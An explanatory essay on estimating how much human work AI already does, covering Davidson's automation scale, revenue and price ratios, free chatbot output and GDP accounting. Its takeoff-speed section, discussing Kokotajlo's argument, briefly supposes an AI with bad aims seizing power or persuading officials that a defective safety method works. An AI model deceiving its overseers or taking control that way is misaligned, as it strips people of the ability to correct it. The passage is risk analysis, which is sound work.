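# Measuring How Much Work AI Can Already Do When Its Output Is Free or Underpriced

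## The scale from no automation to full automation

Economists, forecasters and AI companies use several methods to estimate how much human work artificial intelligence (AI) can do. The two most familiar figures are AI companies' revenue and AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP). Revenue is the money a company takes in from its customers before paying its costs. GDP is the market value of what a country produces in a year for final use. It excludes goods and services that businesses use up in production, such as the flour a baker buys, because the price of the bread already includes them.

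Both figures depend mostly on prices paid. A lot of AI output is free, or far cheaper than the same work from a person, so both can make AI look less capable than it is. They can also make it look more capable, because a firm may buy AI tools that its staff hardly use, and a new data center adds to GDP before its machines have done any work.

### Tasks and their weights

To measure what fraction of human work AI can do, researchers split jobs into tasks, because whole jobs are too coarse a unit. A lawyer, for example, drafts clauses, reads case law and calms down clients. AI might draft the clauses well but be no use with the clients.

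Tasks differ in importance, so each one needs a weight. A natural choice is what people earn while doing the task. In an economy of two people, suppose a lawyer works 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour and spends 500 of those hours reviewing contracts, while a clerk works 2,000 hours at $20 an hour and spends 1,000 of them entering data. Together they earn $240,000, of which contract review accounts for $50,000 (21%) and data entry for $20,000 (8%). Contract review takes up 12.5% of their combined hours and data entry 25%. An AI that could do only the data entry would therefore cover 25% of the work if tasks were weighted by hours, but 8% if they were weighted by pay.

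Weighting by pay gives zero weight to anything people do for themselves unpaid, which matters a good deal for chatbots.

### Capacity, use and value

Suppose a woman in Ohio gets a two-page letter in Portuguese from her late uncle's bank. A translator would charge her $60. She pastes the letter into the free version of a chatbot and has it in English a few seconds later.

AI's capacity is the work it could do if people adopted it wherever that made economic sense, and its use is the work it actually does. When someone has AI translate a letter, use rises by one letter, but capacity doesn't change because AI could already have translated it the day before. If a million other people keep paying translators out of habit or because their employers ban chatbots, use stays low and capacity is unaffected. The gap between the two is wide at present. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*,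 by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Value is harder to define, because the letter has several possible values. The AI company received nothing for translating it, a human translator would have charged $60, and the woman might have paid $15 at most, since she could have asked a neighbor who speaks Portuguese. The effect on GDP depends on what she would have done without the AI. If she would have asked the neighbor, GDP doesn't change. If she would have hired the translator, measured spending on translation falls by $60, even though she still gets her translation.

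Multiplying $60 by the number of letters the chatbot translates overstates the value of its work whenever people ask for translations they would never have bought, or when the output is wrong. If the chatbot garbles an account number and the user has to pay someone to check the whole letter, AI has done only part of the task.

### Davidson's scale

Tom Davidson set out a scale for AI capacity in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The scale measures the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He needed it to estimate how much time would pass between AI that can do a sizeable part of human cognitive work and AI that can do all of it.

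"Cognitive" is broad here. It takes in everything a person could in principle do remotely, plus whatever the brain does in a physical job. A plumber working out why a pipe is knocking is doing a cognitive task; turning the wrench is not one. The longer *Takeoff speeds report*, in which Davidson works out the definitions, gives the weight of a task *T* as

$$w_T = \frac{\sum_i h_{i,T}\, p_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

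where *h* is the time person *i* spends on the task, *p* is that person's hourly pay and *E* is everything that person earns. This is the lawyer-and-clerk sum with the whole workforce in it. Fixing the weights at 2020 is a sensible precaution. Once AI does a task cheaply, people earn less from it, and with up-to-date weights the task would shrink on the scale just as AI took it over.

AI can "readily" do a task if it would be profitable for organizations to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and if they could make those changes within a year by treating them as a priority. A task can meet both conditions even if no firm has tried to automate it, so the scale measures what AI could do, not directly how much organizations use it.

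Davidson also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task if a single running copy can do it, but automating the task requires running enough copies to replace everyone now doing it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI automates email only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. An AI that could perform half of all cognitive tasks, but with computing power for just one copy, would have automated almost nothing. Full automation, at 100%, therefore requires both the ability to perform the tasks and enough copies to do them all. Davidson expected that computing power would seldom be the limit, and estimates near the top of the scale depend heavily on that assumption.

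He measures the final stretch from 20%, and calls the choice "fairly arbitrary". At 5%, one isolated success such as self-driving vehicles could account for the whole figure. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the world, and the clock would start too late. In money, 20% is large. Davidson takes world GDP to be about $100 trillion and assumes that about half of it goes to workers, so a fifth of their work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. (Similar arithmetic, starting from estimates of the AI market, led him to put AI below 1% in 2023.)

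Davidson acknowledges several weaknesses in the scale. Nobody has a straightforward way to measure the percentage. The set of tasks also changes as people invent new ones, some of which will exist only because of AI. Whether AI can do one task may also depend on whether neighboring tasks are already automated, and his model doesn't account for this.

Saying that AI can perform a task also leaves out the price. Davidson doesn't worry much about this because of a rough calculation. In 2023 an advanced AI chip rented for about $1 an hour, and a common estimate puts the human brain at about ten times that chip's computing speed, so matching a brain's computing speed would cost about $10 an hour. He adds that demand for chips could push the price up, and that the first AI able to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run. In the second case, he says, it makes more sense to track when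 automation becomes profitable than when AI can first do the task.

### Why the position matters for AI risk

People who study catastrophic risks from AI use "takeoff" to mean the transition from limited AI to AI that can do everything people can do. A quick takeoff leaves less time to learn from small failures before large ones happen, and to test safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It also gives rivals less time to catch up with the leader. In Davidson's simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was about three years, with a tenth of the runs taking under ten months and a tenth taking more than twelve years. Someone who believed AI was at 2% when it was at 20% would think takeoff had barely begun.

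An older way of timing takeoff uses world output rather than a list of tasks. In the essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. For comparison, the last doubling in Davidson's historical table, which ends in 2019, took 19 years.

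Christiano's argument for expecting a slow takeoff is roughly that someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful one, because the worse one is easier to build. It would still be enormously useful, since developers try to make useful things and investors pay for them. If a company can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier another company could have profited by spending half as much on one that transformed the economy. So growth should become very strange and very visible before the most dangerous systems exist.

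Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1 unit, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is also 1 unit, because the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years earlier, AI was producing about 1% of human output, so the total had grown from 1.01 units to 2, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling. The takeoff is just barely slow, since output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown by only about 12% over the previous four years, so people watching GDP would have had little warning.

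The tripling case comes from Christiano's reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. The post argued that even steady AI progress may hardly raise GDP until late. In his reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30% to 40–50%, though nearly all of it lay in cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also expected people and AI to complement each other for some time, which would slow things down.

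In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher on AI risk, argued that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come well before any visible disaster. Faster GDP growth and the point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the capabilities are closely linked and that the delays are similar.

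Kokotajlo argued that faster growth could easily come second. He explained in a comment that he meant growth of about 9% a year or more, which doubles the economy in eight years. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires automating a great many jobs with AI that is cheaper than the workers, whereas steering a political faction might take only one system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Conquest can also be faster than building factories, which takes years. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with bad aims might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the right officials that a defective safety method worked. Or rival governments might keep their best systems off the market. Kokotajlo compares this to European colonialism. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He warns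 against relying too heavily on this parallel, which seems right, since it is a single case that he chose to fit his argument.

A related objection is that greater ability may not lead to much more output. Christiano had argued in the 2018 essay that delays in deployment would shrink as AI got more powerful, with a period of moderate delays in between. In a 2021 debate with Christiano about the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects takeoff to be abrupt, objected that flawless machine translation could arrive years before human-level AI without doubling world GDP, because language is not the only barrier to trade and hiring across borders. As with the letter from the Portuguese bank, but across the world economy, AI would be able to do a lot of work while adding only modest value to the accounts.

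The best reply to Kokotajlo is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to seize power, so growth should accelerate somewhat before AI can seize power. He answered that growth might not accelerate until AI had automated about 30% of human tasks, and that by then it could well have the skills for at least one route to the point of no return. The 30% figure is illustrative. The two sides disagree about how early AI will gain the dangerous skills relative to all the others, and neither had data on that.

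Kokotajlo's more modest claim, that GDP is a late and noisy sign of capability, is much better supported. If AI reached 20% on Davidson's scale and businesses took ten years to adopt it, the extra $10 trillion would raise world growth by only about one percentage point a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, hold that an explosion in capabilities is already under way but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. The AI company Anthropic has published scenarios with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Even the last, which Anthropic labels extreme, would take almost five years to double output, longer than Christiano's four-year mark.

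As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) put growth in American output and productivity near historical averages. Kokotajlo and Christiano could both have expected that at this stage, so it doesn't settle their dispute. It is also only weak evidence that AI's capacity is small.

Davidson puts capability first because he agrees that GDP lags, but he concedes that his percentages are harder to track and risk being "made-up concepts". Kokotajlo thought the market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than GDP. Anyone placing today's AI on the scale has to work from indirect evidence: company revenue, GDP, surveys of what free products are worth to their users, ratings of which tasks AI could do or speed up, tests on real work, field experiments in workplaces, and records of what people use AI for.

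## AI revenue as a measure of work done

Davidson put AI's share of work below 1% in 2023 by comparing the size of the AI market with workers' pay. Workers worldwide earned about $50 trillion a year, so 1% of their work was worth about $500 billion. Published estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, or at most 0.2% of all pay.

This comparison assumes that AI work sells for what the same work costs when people do it. Suppose companies around the world pay clerks $500 billion a year to enter data, then replace all of them with AI that costs $50 billion. AI would then be doing 1% of the world's work, but its revenue would suggest only 0.1%. Davidson saw at least part of the problem. In the footnotes to his report for Open Philanthropy, he acknowledged that AI might add more to GDP than the size of its market, and that he didn't know how reliable the market estimates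 were.

### Putting the price into the formula

The missing quantity is the price ratio, meaning what a user pays for a piece of AI work divided by what the same work would cost if a person did it. If a translator charges $60 for a letter and an AI service charges $3, the price ratio is 0.05. Dividing revenue by the price ratio turns it back into the cost of the human work. Work that AI does free has to go in separately, because it brings in no revenue at all. So

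$$\text{share of work} = \frac{R/p + F}{W}$$

where *R* is a year's AI revenue, *p* is the price ratio, *F* is what people would have charged for the work AI does free, and *W* is everything that workers earn.

If AI revenue is $150 billion, total pay is $50 trillion and no work is free, AI's share of work is 0.3% at a price ratio of 1, which is Davidson's assumption. The share is 3% at a ratio of 0.1 and 15% at 0.02, not far below the 20% at which Davidson starts timing takeoff. Revenue is the same in all three cases, so someone who knows only the revenue can't tell which is right.

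The price ratio also has to be averaged correctly, because a simple average can greatly understate the share of work AI does. Suppose half of the $150 billion buys work at a ratio of 0.5 and the other half buys work at 0.01. The simple average is 0.255, which gives a share of 1.2%. But people would have charged $150 billion for the first half's work and $7.5 trillion for the second half's, so the true share is 15.3%, nearly all of it from the second half. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the price ratio of the cheapest widely used AI work, and on whether that work is as good as the human work it is compared with.

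Total pay is also a rough figure. It includes pay for physical work, which doesn't belong on a scale of cognitive tasks. If 60% of pay is for cognitive work, every share above rises by two thirds. World GDP has grown since 2023, which lowers the shares. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the price ratio, which could be 1 or 0.02.

The formula estimates use, not capacity, because a firm that still sends its letters to a translator pays AI companies nothing.

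### Revenue in late 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in $16.8 billion in the same quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. At that rate, the two companies would take in about $107 billion a year.

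Both companies also quote a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). A run rate is less certain than revenue. OpenAI calculates its own by adding a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year to the money from active subscriptions. In late September, Mills (*Scoop*, 2026) put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, but Landymore's account implies about $50 billion for the same time.

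Adding up two companies' revenues leaves out Google, Microsoft, the Chinese developers and all the firms that build products on other companies' models. Including them would count some of the money several times. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a newsletter's summary of a report by the research group Exponential View, gives an example. A customer pays $100 to Cursor, which sells a tool for writing code. About $60 of that goes to Anthropic or OpenAI, which pays about $30 of it to a cloud company for computing. The three companies' revenues total $190, though the customer spent $100. Exponential View modeled the finances of more than 1,000 firms to remove this overlap, and estimated revenue of $110 billion for the twelve months to mid-2026, with sales by then running at $175 billion a year.

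The table puts these totals through the formula, again with $50 trillion of pay and nothing for free work.

| Yearly revenue | Price ratio 1 | Price ratio 0.1 | Price ratio 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, third quarter times four: $107 billion | 0.2% | 2.1% | 10.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, latest run rates: $131 billion | 0.3% | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| Whole market in mid-2026, Exponential View: $175 billion | 0.35% | 3.5% | 17.5% |

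The answer changes by less than a factor of two between rows but by a factor of fifty between columns, so the rest of the problem is to find out what AI work costs compared with human work. Looser definitions of revenue would spread out the rows too. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* finds a 40-fold range among four widely cited figures for business AI revenue from 2025.

### Who pays

Most consumers who use a chatbot pay nothing for it. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the card payments of 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, about 2.9% of them were paying for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Nearly all of these subscribers were on plans costing $30 a month or less.

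In a Stanford survey, 25.5% of AI users reported having paid access, far more than the 2.9% of consumers that Egan and colleagues found paying in card data. Part of the difference is that the 2.9% is a share of all consumers, including those who never use AI. But this would explain the whole gap only if about 11% of consumers used AI, and the real proportion is much higher. The rest of the gap probably comes from what counts as paying. People who get a subscription through an employer, a university or a relative's plan have paid access but make no card payment. Egan and colleagues also deliberately exclude business accounts and look mainly at four providers. People who agree to answer questions about AI may also be more enthusiastic about it than most. The card data are the better guide to consumer spending, but the survey probably gives a better estimate of how many people can use the paid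 versions.

Consumer subscriptions from those few payers made up about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, according to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite. Free-tier users contribute nothing to *R*, so *F* has to include their use.

Nobody outside the companies can measure *F* directly. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives no count of its users. Anthropic books the computing that free users consume under sales and marketing, which totaled $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Since that total also includes advertising, salaries and fees to partners, free computing must have cost less. But the cost of that computing doesn't measure what people would have charged for the same work.

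As a hypothetical example, if 500 million people each got two hours of work a month from free chatbots that a person would have charged $15 an hour for, *F* would be $180 billion a year. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate, and it would add 0.36 percentage points to the share of work. The free work would more than double the total at a price ratio of 1, but would increase it only slightly at 0.02 because the paid work would already be so large.

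Only tasks that other people do for pay belong in *F*. A free chatbot that writes a shop owner's advertisement is doing a copywriter's work. One that keeps somebody company through a sleepless night mostly isn't doing anyone's job, however much that person values it. (What users say free AI is worth to them is a separate question, which economists study with surveys.)

OpenAI's advertising business is growing rapidly, according to a company spokesman quoted by Landymore. But advertisers pay for attention, and what they pay has no fixed relation to the work the chatbot did for the person looking at the ad. Dividing ad revenue by a price ratio would therefore be a mistake, so the work still belongs in *F* even though OpenAI earned money from it.

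### Subscriptions and the cost of computing

A flat subscription has no single price ratio, because the user pays the same for one question as for a thousand. If a plan costs $20 a month and a person would charge $30 an hour for the same work, the ratio is 0.67 for a subscriber who gets one hour of work from it in a month and 0.03 for one who gets twenty hours. A subscriber who doesn't use the plan still pays $20.

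Business spending leaves the same uncertainty. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users who don't write code cost under $75 a month on average in Anthropic's plan for large organizations. The top 5% of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cost about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻. Suppose an office worker costs an employer $7,500 a month, so $75 is 1% of the worker's cost. For the same $75 bill, the price ratio is 1 if AI does 1% of the job and 0.1 if it does 10%.

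AI may be cheap because investors are covering part of its cost. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), or $13.5 billion according to Landymore. To break even on the same sales, it would have had to charge between 2.1 and 2.4 times as much. This overstates the subsidy to any particular answer, because OpenAI's costs include research and the training of future models. A correction of this size would raise a price ratio of 0.02 to somewhat under 0.05.

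Anthropic's revenue doesn't seem to need the correction for underpricing. Mowshowitz gives the company's adjusted operating profit for the quarter as 11% of revenue. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, that figure excludes stock-based pay and some charitable contributions. Revenue was 1.72 times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, mostly because it had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. That spending covers more than serving customers, so serving them must have cost less than the total.

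None of this shows whether flat subscriptions cover their costs. A heavy user on a $20 plan could easily cost more than $20 to serve, with light users making up the difference, and company-wide totals would hide that loss. But subsidies explain a factor of about two at most, and the columns of the table differ by a factor of fifty. If the true ratio is far below 1, the main reason must be that computing costs much less than human labor.

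### Falling prices and competition

Developers also sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the models. Customers pay by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. The average API price for a given level of performance fell from about $17 per million tokens to about $2 in 18 months, according to Business Engineer. Performance equal to that of GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of 2023, cost $30 per million tokens that year and costs about ten cents now. Some economists build price indexes from data like these to correct GDP.

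If the price of a fixed job falls by 90% and customers respond by buying ten times as much of it, revenue stays the same while AI does ten times the work. Something similar seems to be happening. According to Exponential View, the number of tokens that models process grew 14-fold in a year, while the combined revenue of model developers and app makers grew about threefold.

Tokens are a poor unit of work. A model uses about 1,190 tokens on a coding question answered in one go, while an agent working alone on a coding task uses about 4.17 million. The single answer cost two cents at the old price of $17 per million tokens, and the agent's task costs about $8 at the new price of $2 per million. The agent does more work, but hardly 3,500 times more, even though it uses about 3,500 times as many tokens. It uses a good part of them to reread files and retry things that didn't work.

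The cost of a finished task is a better guide. Rijo reports that Anthropic claims in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If that's right, a customer who spent the same amount as before would get two thirds more done. But the figure comes from the seller, and the customers' tasks may not be much like most people's work.

Competition is a large part of why prices fall. Egan and colleagues found that only 20% to 45% of paying consumers, depending on the provider, were still paying the same provider a year later, and that switching rose around the release of major new models. Using a model of the market, they also estimated that consumers are very sensitive to price and care much more about having some AI than about which company provides it. They conclude that users will keep a large share of the value unless one company's models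 pull clearly ahead on quality. Businesses can switch too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has promised to buy huge amounts of computing while its customers can leave at any time.

OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send each request to whichever model they choose, provides some direct evidence that buyers shop around. In one year the combined share of its tokens going to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 33%, according to Business Engineer, with cheaper Chinese models such as DeepSeek taking up the difference. OpenRouter's users make more effort than most buyers to compare models, so the market as a whole is surely moving more slowly.

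If one company owned the only model able to translate, it could charge $55 for a letter that a human translator would do for $60. Its revenue would be close to the human cost of the work, and Davidson's comparison would be roughly accurate. If the company had ten rivals with equally good models, the price of the same translation would fall toward the cost of the computing, perhaps a few cents. In a competitive market, revenue depends more on the cost of computing than on the amount of human work AI is doing.

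That cost can rise as well as fall. According to Business Engineer, renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for a year initially cost $3.05 an hour. The rate fell to $1.70 by mid-2025 and has since risen to $2.40 as more people ran AI models. Davidson had warned that demand for chips could raise prices. The 40% increase is still small compared with the 90% fall in the price of a given level of performance.

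### The price ratio of a whole project

Price ratios for whole projects are hard to find because few customers know both what they paid for AI and what the alternative would have cost. Suppose a software company has AI agents rewrite a large program in a different programming language. One engineer runs the project for three and a half months, with some help from the rest of the team, and the AI bill is $120,000. The company estimates that without AI, the job would have taken the whole team a year or two.

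If a team has eight people who each cost $250,000 a year, a team-year costs $2 million. The work would then have cost $2–4 million without AI, and the AI bill is 3–6% of that.

Counting the engineers' time makes the project look less cheap. On the same assumption, the lead engineer's three and a half months cost about $73,000, and the other seven cost about $128,000 if each gave a quarter of their time. People then cost around $200,000, compared with $120,000 for the AI, and the whole project cost $320,000, or 8–16% of what the old way would have cost. The price ratio changes much less. Subtracting the $200,000 of work that people still did leaves $1.8–3.8 million of work that AI did for $120,000, a ratio of 0.03 to 0.07.

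Even if a real rewrite had this ratio, most other work would probably have a higher one, because a rewrite starts from a running program that gives the AI an exact description of what the new version must do and something to check it against. The ratio also depends on the company's own guess of a year or two, which nobody would ever test. And the company might never have spent $2 million or more on the rewrite, in which case AI would have done a great deal of work that people would not otherwise have done.

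### When low revenue means little work

A simpler explanation for low revenue is that AI can't yet do much of firms' work, since people pay for what works. If AI could do a firm's work for 2% of what its staff cost, the firm would have good reason to buy a great deal of it, but most firms buy very little. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, quotes Exponential View's judgment that AI is "a rounding error" in the accounts of even the biggest corporate spenders. Uber lets its engineers spend up to $1,500 a month each on AI, which puts it in the top tenth of 70,000 American businesses by AI spending per employee. If all 5,000 engineers spent the maximum, the cost would be about $90 million a year, compared with the $14 billion that Uber spends on its people.

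OpenAI's revenue this fall also fits the simple reading. Its run rate barely moved between the end of September and the end of November. Landymore's sources blamed the newest model, GPT-6.2, which disappointed customers, who didn't raise their spending. The amount of work may still have grown, since OpenAI had been cutting prices aggressively, but the price cuts are the only evidence for that. The simpler explanation is that customers would have spent more on a better model. Revenue carries information about how useful AI is, but it is better for comparing two products, or the same company in two successive years, than for estimating AI's share of all work.

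Slow adoption accounts for some of the low spending. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to 华尔街见闻, meaning that existing business customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before. Many of them must have started with small trials, which makes such growth easier, but firms don't usually expand a failed trial that much. Consumers seem less convinced. At most 45% of those who take out a plan still have it a year later. Some of those who left went to a rival, but others must have decided that the free version was good enough or that AI wasn't worth $20 a month.

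Revenue can also overstate how much work AI does. A company may buy AI accounts for every employee because its board wants an AI strategy, and the seller records the same revenue whether or not anyone uses them. Exponential View reviewed what large American companies told investors about AI between late 2022 and early 2026. About 70% of the claims concerned lower costs, saved time or higher throughput, and only 6% concerned extra sales. Managers who have just bought a tool have an incentive to report that it saves time.

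Unused output raises the true price ratio. If AI drafts a contract for $2 that a lawyer would draft for $100, the ratio appears to be 0.02. But if the lawyer throws away every second draft, each usable one costs $4. If the lawyer also spends $40 worth of time checking each usable draft, AI has done only $60 of the work, and the ratio is 0.07. If checking takes $100 worth of time, AI has done no useful work, but the AI company still receives $4 in revenue.

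Dividing revenue by 0.02 also assumes that people would have bought all of the AI work at fifty times the price, and mostly they wouldn't have. Business Engineer estimates that a 10% price cut leads customers to use 12–18% more tokens. If that response held throughout a 90% fall in price, use would grow between 16-fold and 63-fold, and customers would have bought only 2–6% of the new volume at the old price. Extending the estimate that far is risky, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. The extra work may well be good evidence of what AI can do, but it doesn't show that AI has taken over the same amount of work from people.

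A partial fix is to apply the formula to one kind of work at a time and cap each result at what people earn from that work. If programmers earned 3% of all pay, AI's software work could count for at most 3%, however much software customers ordered. The cap matters because so much of the spending on AI comes from programmers.

Spending on Claude for office workers who don't program provides another check on the right-hand column of the table. Their employers spend $75 a month per worker, which at a price ratio of 0.02 would buy $3,750 worth of work. That would be half the job of a worker who costs $7,500 a month, and employers would surely have noticed if Claude were doing that much.

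## GDP and the national accounts

The $75 a month that an employer spends on Claude for an office worker adds nothing directly to GDP because Claude is an intermediate input, like a baker's flour. If the same worker bought a $20 subscription for personal use, GDP would rise by $20. AI companies count both sums as revenue.

Statisticians calculate GDP from the national accounts, a set of tables showing who produced what and who bought it. The American tables have no line for AI, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the official figures. Even BEA staff have to estimate AI's effect indirectly, because AI sales are recorded under cloud computing, software publishing, professional services and many other headings.

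### One answer in four cases

Suppose again that a chatbot translates a letter from Portuguese, and that a translator would charge $60 for the same job. The reader might be the woman in Ohio, or a carpenter whose customer has written to describe the table she wants. The carpenter will sell the table for $500. Either reader can use a free chatbot or one that charges $3 for the translation.

If the woman uses the free chatbot, GDP includes nothing for the answer. If she pays $3, GDP includes the $3 as household consumption.

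One way to calculate GDP is to add up every firm's value added, meaning its sales minus the intermediate inputs it bought. If we ignore the cost of the wood, a carpenter who hires the translator adds $440 of value and the translator adds $60. With a free chatbot, the carpenter adds the whole $500. With the paid chatbot, the carpenter adds $497 and the AI company adds $3. The total is always $500, the price of the table.

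| Who uses the answer | What GDP includes for it | Immediate change in GDP if it replaces the translator |
|---|---|---|
| Household, free | Nothing | Falls by $60 |
| Household, paid | $3 | Falls by $57 |
| Firm, free | Nothing | None |
| Firm, paid | Nothing beyond the price of the table | None |

The last column covers only the immediate effect. The woman will probably spend the money she saved on something else, and the translator will look for other work. If the translator starts teaching Portuguese, the country has the table, the translated letter and the lessons, and GDP is higher than before. That increase is AI's real contribution to output, but the national accounts record it as education.

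If the carpenter lives in Lisbon, however, the $3 paid to an American AI company is an export and adds to American GDP. AI software that a firm owns and uses for years counts as investment, which is part of GDP, while a subscription to similar software over the internet usually counts as an intermediate input. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, argue that some of this cloud spending is really investment or the use of capital, so the accounts understate how much AI capital firms outside the software industry use.

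Statisticians often value government services by what they cost to provide, because nobody buys them at a market price. If a welfare office uses AI to handle the same number of claims with half the staff, its measured output can fall even though claimants get the same service. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect a similar effect in private services. If a chatbot correctly tells a patient that they don't need to see a doctor, a paid appointment disappears from the accounts, but the patient is no worse off.

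Real GDP growth also depends on how prices are measured, because statisticians divide spending by a price index to remove inflation. Suppose a law firm starts using AI and cuts its fee for a standard contract from $1,000 to $400, but sells the same number of contracts. Its measured real output stays the same if the price index reflects the whole cut, but falls by 60% if the index misses it. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn of this distortion in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

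### Free answers as barter

*The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026), another BEA working paper, proposes a way to include free AI in GDP, along with every other kind of free content, from television to company websites. It treats the exchange as barter, in which users get the content in return for looking at advertising or handing over personal data.

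Their simple example has a soap maker that buys advertising slots from a company running a free AI service. Say the slots cost $10. In the official accounts, the AI company produces $10 worth of advertising, the soap maker uses it up, and GDP is the value of the soap. The AI answers are nowhere. In the barter version, the AI company also produces $10 worth of answers, because the authors value free content at what it costs to produce. If people at home get $6 worth of the answers and people at work get $4 worth, GDP rises by $6. The other $4 is an intermediate input. In general,

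$$\text{adjusted GDP} = \text{GDP} + C - B$$

where *C* is the production cost of free content and *B* is the part that businesses use. Free AI used by firms therefore adds nothing directly, even after the repair. For chatbots without advertising, the authors treat the free version as marketing for the paid one.

Valuing answers at cost is how the accounts treat much else that has no price, so the result fits with the rest of GDP. But if the woman's translation takes a cent's worth of computing, the repair adds one cent, although a translator would have charged $60. (A rival proposal, GDP-B, would add what free products are worth to their users.)

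Including free content raises average annual growth in real American GDP by 0.04 percentage points from 1929 to 1995, 0.09 from 1995 to 2022, and 0.22 from 2022 to 2025. Nakamura and colleagues don't give a separate figure for AI, but they think it probably explains the jump after 2022.

The size of the jump depends heavily on prices. Over 2015–2025, free content added 0.03 percentage points a year to GDP growth before adjusting for prices and 0.15 points after, so falling prices account for most of the effect. The price index for AI is an average of two others. One tracks cloud computing, whose price has been fairly stable since 2016. The other is based on the size of the datasets used to train AI, which has doubled every eight months, or grown 2.8-fold a year. If the price falls in proportion, it drops by 65% a year. A geometric average of that drop and a flat cloud price gives a fall of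 about 41% a year, the rate in the paper.

Dataset growth is a poor stand-in for the price of an answer, because training data is an input to a model, and doubling it doesn't make the answers twice as good or half as expensive. The other data behind the estimates are also weakest for the years when AI mattered. The main survey used to split work from personal use ended in 2016. The paper extends it with another survey and its authors' judgment, then applies the same split to AI. From 2023 on, the paper draws on fewer official surveys and extrapolates marketing costs from the revenue of one industry. It calls the estimates preliminary. The 0.22 could be well off in either direction, though free content valued at cost would have to be much larger than estimated to change the overall picture of growth.

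### Output measured from computing power

A free answer uses the same chips as a paid one. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, take advantage of this by measuring AI output from computing power instead of sales. They start with the electricity that American AI data centers use, work out how many hours of chip time it could power, and multiply by what it costs to rent each kind of chip. This gives $37 billion of computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but did this research in other posts.)

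To get from computing to what they call "AI GDP", they imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island. The island imports electricity and labor, exports answers, and invests in new models. Its GDP in 2025 was

$$110 + 164 - 12 - 11 \approx 251 \text{ billion dollars}$$

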